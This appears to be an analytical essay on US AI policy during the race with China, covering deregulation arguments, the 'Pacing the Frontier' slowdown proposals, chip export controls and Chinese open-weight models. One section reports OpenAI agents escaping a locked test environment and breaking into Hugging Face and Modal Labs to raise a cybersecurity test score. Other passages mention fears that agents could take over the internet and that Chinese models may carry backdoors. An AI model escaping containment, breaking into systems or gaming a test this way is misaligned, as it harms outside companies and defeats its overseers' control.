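OpenAI pushed the argument furthest. It warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", the target date in China's 2017 plan. On copyright, it wrote that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers had unlimited data and American companies could not rely on fair use, the legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Newspapers and authors were already suing OpenAI over such copying, so the company was citing national security to ask for help with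 its own lawsuits.

That does not make the request wrong, since Chinese companies would probably train on the same books whatever American courts decided. But so far copyright has cost American companies money without stopping them from competing. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for downloading pirated books, and a year later, by Karpf's account, it was winning the commercial race. The judge had ruled that the training itself was fair use, however, so the case does not fully test OpenAI's warning.

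### The argument by its premises

The companies rarely set out the whole argument, but it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The United States and China are racing to build the most capable AI.
2. Regulation slows American companies down.
3. The country that loses the race will suffer gravely.
4. The United States should therefore regulate less.

Suppose a rule delays American companies by *m* months, each month of delay reduces national security by *v*, and the rule prevents harm to national security of *b*. The rule is worth having if *b* is greater than *m* × *v*. Fear of China is a reason to think *v* is large, but the conclusion also depends on *m* and *b*, which differ from rule to rule and can't be inferred from that fear. For example, the delay is close to zero for a requirement to report test results that a company already has, but long for a licence that takes a year to obtain.

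In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, criticizes this missing step. He calls the argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and describes it as the view that every extra month of speed is worth more than any reduction in risk. In the terms above, that would mean *m* × *v* is greater than *b* for every rule. He accepts that governments are competing but asks whether deregulation would give them the security they want.

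Abiri argues that AI spreads too quickly for any country to stay ahead for long. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so a country that gives up safeguards gains only a short advantage. He describes this as trading permanent safety for temporary speed, but that overstates the loss, since a legislature can pass a repealed safety law again.

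The best reply is that even a short lead could be decisive if AI begins to improve itself. A company whose model speeds up its research gets its next model sooner, and that model speeds up the research further, so a lead of a few months might grow instead of shrinking. Abiri's evidence comes from before AI did much AI research. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in September 2026 that this process of self-improvement had begun across the industry, but he gave it as a reason to slow down, because it could move faster than people's ability to control the systems.

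Abiri denies that regulation usually slows companies. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped to create the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. Much of the research he cites is about pollution. It includes a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, who found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology.

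Pollution is an imperfect comparison, because a limit on exhaust fumes rewards a company for inventing a cleaner car, while a compulsory wait before release delays even the safest model. The premise is true of licences and waiting periods, but doubtful for reporting duties and technical standards. In *Trump sees the China threat*, Brian Babin, a Republican congressman from Texas, argues that the race depends on "smart policy, not government control" (Babin, 2026), which leaves room for some rules.

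In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks which abilities count toward a lead, how large the lead has to be, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. The companies' submissions do not answer these questions. The premise that the loser of the race would suffer is plausible for particular abilities, such as finding flaws in an enemy's software, where being first by a few weeks could matter.

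Abiri answers that deregulation would itself cause grave harm. He expects cyberattacks and automated misinformation in the near term, wider access to biological weapons in the medium term, and systems that nobody can control in the long term. He took this three-part division from Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony.

Defenders of the race argument can reply that American rules would not stop a terrorist from downloading a Chinese model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was the largest open-weight model in the world when it was released in July 2026. This is a serious objection to relying on domestic rules alone, but it is a stronger argument for better defences and an agreement with China than for leaving American models untested.

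Abiri thinks the argument survives because it suits companies that want freedom and politicians who want simple stories. That may explain why people repeat it, but its premises could still be true.

### The same premise, opposite requests

Anthropic agreed that the United States was in a race with China and that losing would be dangerous, and it asked for more government action. In its March 2025 submission, it called for tests of both American and foreign models, citing DeepSeek's R1, which in Anthropic's trials had answered most questions about making biological weapons. It also wanted chip restrictions to slow China's progress.

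Anthropic kept to this position in 2026. In a January essay, Amodei supported laws requiring openness about AI models and wrote that "we should absolutely not be selling chips" to the Chinese Communist Party, as Quartz reported. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July the company urged tighter export controls and complained that Chinese rivals were catching up through unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

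The same month, Nvidia reached a different conclusion in an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which more than 100 companies signed, including Google, Microsoft and IBM. The signatories asked Washington not to restrict open-weight models, arguing that American leadership depended on them. Anthropic did not sign. According to Willison (2026), Amodei responded by again warning of authoritarian governments with better models than America's, and said that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open weights.

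All these requests suited the companies that made them. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with open ones. But the testing Anthropic requested would also apply to its own products, so self-interest explains that request less fully.

Executives differ in their trust in technology as well as in their requests. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) studied 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025, looking for excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. He labelled sentences for or against this attitude and gave each text two scores. Adherence is the difference between the points for and against, and balance is the smaller total as a percentage of the larger. A text with 30 points for and 10 against would score 20 for adherence and 33% for balance.

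Pérez-Urbina found a wide range of positions, so the industry should not be treated as having a single view. The positions moved further apart after the release of ChatGPT, while enthusiasm for technology rose overall. Executives often mentioned a risk only to introduce a technological solution to it. Pérez-Urbina's scores measure faith in technology, not use of the argument from China, so they cannot show that fear of China caused the change.

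### Money for elections

The companies and their owners also supported candidates through super PACs. Leading the Future, which opponents of state AI laws founded in August 2025, said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its main backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored a state AI safety law. The group claimed that the law threatened American competitiveness and national security.

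Meta had committed about $65 million to its own committees for state elections by February 2026. That month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, lead the group, and they hoped to raise $50 million to $75 million.

| Group | Main known backers | Amount | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
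| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman | $125 million raised | End of 2025 |
| Meta's committees | Meta | $65 million committed | February 2026 |
| Public First Action | Anthropic | $20 million from Anthropic | February 2026 |

On these figures, the groups that wanted lighter regulation had more than nine times as much money, but the totals come from the start of the election year and do not cover the campaign for the November 2026 midterms. Public First Action also supports export controls on AI chips, so donors on both sides were paying to promote American leadership over China.

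### "Pacing the Frontier"

OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment. They had broken into Hugging Face and another company, Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused model training. He later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

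Employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on Tuesday 28 July, a week after the announcement. The Internet Governance Project mistakenly places it two days after Nvidia's letter of 24 July. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), published the same day as the statement, reported 1,134 signatories. A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has the same total, of whom 867 gave their names and 267 stayed anonymous. People kept signing after that. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) reported 1,273 on 30 July, and Willison found 1,324 on 2 August.

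The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that would make a slowdown possible, but they did not ask for an immediate one. Their reasoning, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

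This is the race argument with a different conclusion. Economists call this kind of race a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each value a safe, slow race at 3 and a dangerous, fast one at 1. If one company rushes while the other waits, the first gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each company does better by rushing, so both rush and get 1 when they could have had 3. Deregulation makes rushing easier, while an enforceable agreement would let both wait.

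OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, but only for "some point in the future". By September Pachocki was more urgent. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as writing that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep growing its models at full speed for much longer.

Altman had also become more comfortable with government review. That month he called the administration's examination of OpenAI's Astra model before its release a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). His praise did not contradict his 2025 testimony outright, because the review was voluntary.

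### Amodei's proposals

Amodei's position changed the most. In his January essay, he had called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would keep going. On 12 September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models improve. He said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and because the Hugging Face break-in convinced him that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

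He proposed three steps:

- Companies would give outside evaluators, working inside the company, access much like an employee's.
- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government help where the law makes that difficult.
- Democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, with ways to check that they kept it.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once. Karpf reported that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the plan.

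Amodei still made the race with China part of his case. He argued that a coordinated slowdown could allow an extra year or two for safety research without giving up America's lead. He also asked Washington to block sales of powerful chips and chipmaking machines to China, and to restrict China's use of data centres abroad. Jake Sullivan's reasoning under Biden was similar: a country far ahead of its rivals can be careful without losing its lead.

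On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out what a law should contain. He still rejected a pause, arguing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland (2026) quotes the main provisions in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing and admit evaluators. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. For an initial period of 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to help build later ones.

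In March 2025 OpenAI and Google had wanted federal action to shield them from state laws. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wanted states to remain free to go further than Congress in most areas and opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm. He also backed three bills to tighten chip controls.

Anthropic itself promised to wait 14 days and to delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news.

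### Two opposite complaints

Amodei's critics disagreed about whether he was asking for too much or too little. Leavy (2026) argued in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that the September plan would help China in the AI race. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared AI companies to a car near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He wrote that Amodei was offering to slow from 90 km/h to 85 when the driver needed to stop.

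Estimates of the delay support Häggström. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated that a 60-day wait after each new model would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland similarly estimated that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He put the effect of Anthropic's six-week training delay at two or three days.

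These results are not independent, because Gould and Bostock used a model from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works. Lifland stresses how uncertain the model is. Still, four months is far less than the year or two that Amodei hoped for. It could also be a large part of America's lead over China, if that lead is only months long. Leavy's worry and Häggström's can therefore both be right.

Other critics thought the combination made no sense. The Internet Governance Project pointed out that a worldwide slowdown needs China's cooperation, yet Anthropic wanted to deny China chips and accused Chinese companies of stealing American technology. The group said it was hard to imagine "a more incoherent policy stance". Bauschard also saw a contradiction in Amodei's argument. He asked why, if AI might escape human control, anyone should assume that the United States would still control it after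 winning.

Chinese critics made a similar complaint. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay proof that America wanted "technological hegemony in AI". The technology commentator Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei accepted the need for Chinese cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

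The two aims are logically compatible. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear missiles, while the United States and its allies kept restricting sales of advanced technology to the Soviets. But the two sides had roughly comparable nuclear forces by then, and neither was asking the other to fall further behind. Amodei's plan would require that of China, so China has less reason to agree.

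Some people who want a slowdown would start by negotiating with China instead. The American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) argues that Washington should seriously seek Chinese restraint in return for its own. Lifland would go further and pause American AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the offer was sincere. He would resume development only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to hold China back. This order avoids asking China for help while working against it. It also requires the United States to stop first, which the companies had spent years telling Washington it could not risk.

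## Selling chips or withholding them: two readings of dominance

Anthropic and Nvidia both said they wanted the United States to stay ahead in AI, but Anthropic wanted the government to keep advanced chips from China and Nvidia wanted to sell them there. Trump's supporters were divided in the same way. His stated aim of "global AI dominance" did not settle the argument, because the two sides measured dominance differently.

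China hawks measure dominance by the gap between American and Chinese computing power and models, and try to preserve that gap by denying China advanced technology. Export advocates measure dominance by the share of the world that runs on American technology. They want other countries, sometimes including China, to depend on that technology.

A single sale can shrink the American lead in computing power while raising the share that runs on American chips. Suppose the United States has 80 units of computing power, all on American chips, and China has 20, with 10 on American chips and 10 on Chinese ones. The American lead is four to one, and American chips supply 90% of the total. If Nvidia sells China chips that provide another 20 units, the lead falls to two to one, and the American chips' share rises to about 92%.

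### What each side expects to happen

AI companies need large numbers of advanced chips to train models and to run them for customers. Chinese factories can't make enough, partly because American and allied controls keep the best chipmaking machines from them. Hawks conclude that withholding chips will leave China with fewer and weaker models, which will benefit the American military and economy. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made this case in the Wall Street Journal in January 2025 with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. The argument would be wrong if Chinese factories made up the shortfall, or if Chinese laboratories kept pace with far fewer chips.

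David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, gave the export advocates' definition of dominance at a conference in June 2025. If American technology made up 80% of the world's computing power in five years, he said, "that means that we won" (MeriTalk). A month later he said Huawei having 80% of the market would be a sign that "we did something very, very wrong", according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*. His colleague Sriram Krishnan said "the metric is market share" in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025).

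Export advocates expect sales to create dependence. Developers who have written software for Nvidia's chips need time and money to move it to Huawei's, so one purchase makes the next more likely. Krishnan added that American sales deprive Huawei of revenue it could use to catch up. Fortune (2025) reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, had long complained that export controls would encourage Chinese alternatives and shut American companies out of the market. The argument for exports would fail if Chinese companies bought American chips and moved to domestic ones anyway, or if Beijing stopped them from buying.

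Amodei objected at the same Axios event that chips sold to China help improve Chinese models, which then compete with American ones. A data centre in Brazil that runs a Chinese model on Nvidia chips counts as a success for American hardware and a failure for American models. Krishnan suggested measuring market share by counting the tokens that models process, but these are hard to count, especially for Chinese systems.

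The two camps agreed on more than their slogans suggest. Sacks also wanted "a large compute differential between the United States and China", and saw "good arguments for not selling China our leading-edge semiconductors", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition*. The camps mostly disagreed about whether to sell slightly older chips to China and the best chips to everyone else.

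### Biden's caps and the Gulf agreements

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, his administration issued a rule on "AI diffusion" that set limits for almost the whole world. The table combines terms from the White House (2025) fact sheet and the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New U.S. AI Diffusion Policy*.

| Buyer | Limit on advanced chips |
|---|---|
| 18 close allies, such as Britain and Japan | None |
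| Small orders from any country not under an arms embargo | About 1,700 without a licence |
| Most other countries | 50,000 per country, or 100,000 with a government agreement |
| Approved companies from those countries | 320,000 over two years |
| Approved companies from the US or a close ally | No more than 7% of their computing power in any one other country |
| China, Russia and others under an arms embargo | Effectively zero |

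Biden's officials chose the figure of 320,000 so that a buyer could train a model about twelve months behind the most advanced ones. They also required licences to export the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

The rule was only partly hawkish. The White House wanted "the world's AI" to run "on American rails", an aim consistent with Sacks's views. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, argued in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that every chip sent abroad increases the risk of theft, but also that American companies might need to build large data centres abroad to keep their lead. BIS set the caps in an attempt to address both concerns.

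Ken Glueck, an executive at the software company Oracle, thought the caps were so low that Huawei would meet the remaining demand with help from Chinese subsidies, as it had in 5G networks. Others replied that Huawei struggled to make good AI chips in large numbers. If they were right, countries that reached their cap would have had few Chinese chips to buy, at least at first.

Trump's Commerce Department abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), officials complained that it would have downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". They also warned companies about using Huawei's Ascend chips and about letting Chinese developers train models on American chips. Officials presented both the looser policy for most countries and the stricter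 one for China as a way to "maintain global AI dominance".

Two days later, in Abu Dhabi, Trump attended the unveiling of a planned ten-square-mile AI campus with five gigawatts of capacity. The Emirati company G42 would build it and American companies would run data centres there. In the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the agreement a milestone for "U.S. AI dominance". The United Arab Emirates (UAE) had wanted advanced chips for years, but American officials had feared that the technology would leak to China. TechRepublic's *In ‘Major Milestone,’ US and UAE Team Up* cites Reuters' sources as saying the country might now import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year.

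That would be about three times what Biden's rule allowed an approved local company over two years. But the rule would also have let American cloud companies put up to 7% of their computing power in the UAE, and the White House expected such allowances to amount to hundreds of thousands of chips. So part of the campus might have been possible under his rule.

The first approvals were much smaller. According to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, G42 and the Saudi company Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on strict security conditions. The approvals came on 19 November, six months after the ceremony (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). The first Nvidia chips had reached the UAE by May 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

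### The H20

Trump's policy on selling to China changed three times in 2025, and the first two changes concerned Nvidia's H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay under Biden's limits. It scores about 2,400 on the measure of processing power used since 2022, half the limit of 4,800. But its memory delivers 4,000 gigabytes a second, faster than the memory in the much more powerful H100. A model must read its parameters from memory for every word fragment it writes, so the H20 is good at running models even though it is poor at training them.

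On 9 April the administration began requiring a licence for the H20, which was in effect a ban. China had accounted for 12.5% of Nvidia's sales that quarter, and the company expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next one, according to TrendForce (2025). Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had already fallen from 95% to 50% (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

In July the administration agreed to allow sales again. Lutnick told CNBC that Chinese developers should become "addicted" to American technology, and promised that China would not get even America's third-best chips. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, objected. So did Pottinger and a group of other former officials and specialists, who pointed out that the H20 is good at running models. Fortune described the reversal as part of a trade truce, which suggests that bargaining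 over tariffs influenced the decision, in addition to either theory of dominance.

Trump confirmed in August that Nvidia and its rival AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. Fortune's *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025) called the arrangement potentially unconstitutional, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The arrangement also made little sense on either theory, since a payment to the Treasury does not make a chip less useful to the Chinese army and, as Axios noted, it took money from companies the White House wanted to grow faster.

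The Chinese government then urged companies not to use the H20, according to Capital Brief's *Nvidia modestly beats expectations, launches US$60b buyback, shares fall* (2025), and by mid-September it had told its largest technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips. Axios suggested that Beijing may have accepted Krishnan's argument that buying American chips would hold Huawei back. If so, Chinese officials discouraged the purchases because they agreed with the export advocates that buying American chips would make China dependent on American suppliers.

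### The export order and the H200

Exports to countries other than China caused less argument. On 23 July 2025, Trump signed EO 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, which told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete packages, from chips to applications. The government would help them find buyers and would offer loans and guarantees.

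The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* praised the programme for recognising the importance of "foreign market dominance". Its model was the semiconductor industry, in which American companies had 50.4% of the world market in 2024 although American buyers made up only 19.2% of demand. Mahmood (2026), of the same institute, asked Congress to act decisively against Chinese efforts to acquire American AI illicitly. The two positions are compatible as long as the exports go to countries other than China and stay there.

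On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200. The chip scores about 15,800 for processing power, more than six times the H20's score, and was only one generation behind Nvidia's best, so the decision was hard to reconcile with Lutnick's promise in July. This time the government would take 25%. The Lexington Institute's *Global Dominance for U.S. AI Tech Stack is a National Security Goal* describes the payment as an import duty, due when chips made in Taiwan pass through the United States for inspection, and the Constitution does not forbid taxes on imports.

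Former officials and Democrats attacked the decision. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argued that Trump was solving China's main problem, its shortage of computing power. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, warned that the sales would speed up China's own bid for dominance. On the day of the decision, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of smuggling H100 and H200 chips worth at least $160 million, so prosecutors were still treating unlicensed exports of the H200 as a threat to national security.

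BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put Trump's decision into effect in January. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse applications to export such chips to China. They would now judge each application separately if the chip scored under 21,000 for processing power and had less than 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. Shipments of a chip such as the H200 to China could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers. Sellers also had to show that the exports would not delay American orders, and they had to get a laboratory in the United States to test samples.

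The condition on American orders resembles the GAIN AI Act, a bill from Warren and the Indiana Republican Jim Banks that would have made chipmakers serve American customers first. The Senate included it in its defence bill in 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law. The January rule combined an export advocate's decision with conditions that hawks had wanted.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use American chips without importing them by renting time over the internet on a server in Malaysia. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to such rentals (Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*). That month its foreign affairs committee also approved a bill to let Congress block chip sales to China, as it can block arms sales. Republicans wrote the bill despite Trump's decision on the H200, and most of the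 committee's Democrats voted for it.

The repeal of Biden's rule had also caused confusion about whether Chinese companies outside China needed licences for chips. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the Commerce Department "created the opening" for shipments to these companies when it stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025. BIS (2026) insisted in guidance issued on 31 May 2026 that the companies had needed licences all along, because the requirement predated Biden's rule. Nobody has published a count of the chips they received in the meantime.

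The Commerce Department restricted chip rentals in November, in a rule that BIS (2026) described as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. Commerce officials may have wanted to distance themselves from the rule, but the announcement does not explain the attribution.

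Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the terms, which took effect on 19 November. Suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million units of processing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. An H200 chip counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, which each count for as many units as an H200, so it used nearly three times the limit. Data centres that already served such customers had 90 days to get a licence.

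The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials saw a high risk that buyers would pass them on. US-based companies are exempt if their suppliers file reports. The limit on rentals does not apply to recommendation systems for online shops and social networks.

In the same document, the department formally repealed most of Biden's diffusion rule. Yet Biden's officials had also tried to stop Chinese companies from renting American computing power and had limited exports to those five countries. Trump's version covers far fewer countries and sets no national caps. Even so, the department is in effect admitting that selling freely to everyone except China gives China access to American computing power. In early December, Congress was considering further chip controls in its annual defence bill, according to The Washington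 Sun.

### Have the controls slowed China?

Chinese models have stayed close behind American ones. Mahmood cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that they lagged by seven months on average from 2023 to the start of 2026. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The two figures come from different methods, so they do not prove that the gap halved. In October Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

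The hawks' critics can fairly say that four years of controls have not produced a large lead in models. But nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls, and some of the catching up may come from training on American models' answers. The most direct evidence that chips still matter concerns Moonshot, a Chinese company. Unnamed sources told The Business Times in November 2026 that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to overseas data centres. If that is accurate, renting chips abroad had been weakening the controls, and the new rule could have a large effect.

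Smuggling also weakened the export controls, by an unknown amount. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Stan reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips. This suspicion does not prove that the company broke the law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* that Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after a scandal involving a former Megaspeed executive.

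Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that American chip controls are largely why China concentrated on spreading cheap open-weight models that are nearly as good as the best. A policy meant to preserve America's lead may therefore have helped create a competitor for market share. But Chinese developers also had commercial reasons to give models away, as did Meta, which had no shortage of chips.

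Export advocates have less evidence for their own theory, because Beijing discouraged purchases before dependence could develop. Chinese officials have also become more cautious about selling. In October 2026 they proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers installing restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them over the internet, and it promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. Washington and Beijing now both want foreigners to use their country's AI without being able to build their own from it.

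### Chinese models in American companies

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It competed with Anthropic's Fable 5 on some coding tests and cost $15 per million tokens of output, against $50 for Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). DeepSeek's V4 cost 87 cents. American companies can also run these open-weight models on their own servers and adapt them.

Within days the administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models. Nvidia responded on 24 July with an open letter against restricting open-weight models, although Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that the letter does not directly mention China. According to Microsoft's copy of the letter, the signatories accepted that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" were a legitimate concern but wanted narrow legal remedies. None of the first 25 signatories sold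 access to a closed frontier model, though Google, which does, joined later.

OpenAI did not sign at first either, but its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had more to lose from cheap Chinese competition than Nvidia did, because Nvidia can sell chips to run any model.

Two House Republicans saw the same models as a threat. In April Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the homeland security committee, had opened an investigation into Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They claimed both companies were building products on "Chinese Communist AI models", according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026). Anysphere had used Kimi to build Cursor's Composer 2 model. Airbnb replied that it relied overwhelmingly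 on American models and ran the few Chinese ones it used through American providers, as Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports.

A company that sends its data to a server in China may expose the data to the Chinese government. Airbnb's answer deals with that danger, since a downloaded model on an American server avoids it. It does not deal with hidden flaws in the model itself, which worried Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican. "Backdoors may be embedded into open weight Chinese models", he wrote in a letter quoted by Semafor, and he argued that audits offer only limited assurance. He wanted to ban government agencies and contractors from using Chinese models, and he also asked for strict controls on chips.

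In June 2025, members of both parties had already proposed barring federal agencies from using AI controlled by foreign adversaries, with exceptions for research and counterterrorism (MarketBeat). A ban on government use is easier to enforce than a general ban, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

In a letter to DoorDash, published in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), Moolenaar and Garbarino conceded that companies choose these models for "competitive capabilities, lower costs, greater customization". According to The Record, they nevertheless called the trend a security risk in their report of 20 November and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, but did not recommend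 a ban for all companies.

The chairmen also wanted the United States to build better open models of its own, as Nvidia and its co-signatories had asked in July. Raschka calculated that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the leading closed models, twice as far behind as Kimi.

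## Safety advocates adopt the language of national security

Five senators put the word "dominance" in the title of an AI safety bill on 19 December 2024, five weeks before Trump made "global AI dominance" national policy. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024) would have let the government forbid the release of a dangerous model, a power that Biden's EO 14110 had not created.

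### The "dominance" bill

The sponsors were the Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, the Democrats Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, and Angus King, an independent. They used "dominance" only in the title. Inside, they proposed an "Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office" in the Commerce Department. It would have overseen models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order, in four steps:

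1. The office designs a test of whether a model makes it easier to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat. The baseline is what a person could do without the model, so repeating a textbook would not count against it.
2. The developer runs the test before release and sends in the results.
3. The office may open a review, which it must finish within 90 days.
4. If the developer has not reduced the risks enough, the office may prohibit release.

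Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to ten years, and other violations would have carried fines of up to $1 million a day. Developers would also have had to protect their models from theft. Cloud companies and sellers of advanced chips would have had to check the identities of foreign customers.

In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Hassan's office, the bill's sponsors promised to keep the American industry "dominant over our foreign adversaries". They also promised a "presumption of approval". Under the bill, which does not use that phrase, a developer that had tested its model and notified the reviewing office could have released it unless that office objected.

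AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, a page that tracks the bill, lists no action after its introduction. The Congress ended about two weeks later and Romney retired, so the bill's failure is weak evidence of whether national security language could win votes.

### Aschenbrenner's case for a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner had already argued that safety depended on American power. He had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems more capable than people, until the company dismissed him in spring 2024. That June he published a long essay, "Situational Awareness". He predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do a skilled person's intellectual work, by about 2027 and superintelligence before 2030. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) noted his roots in effective altruism, the movement that many Republicans blamed for Biden's AI policy.

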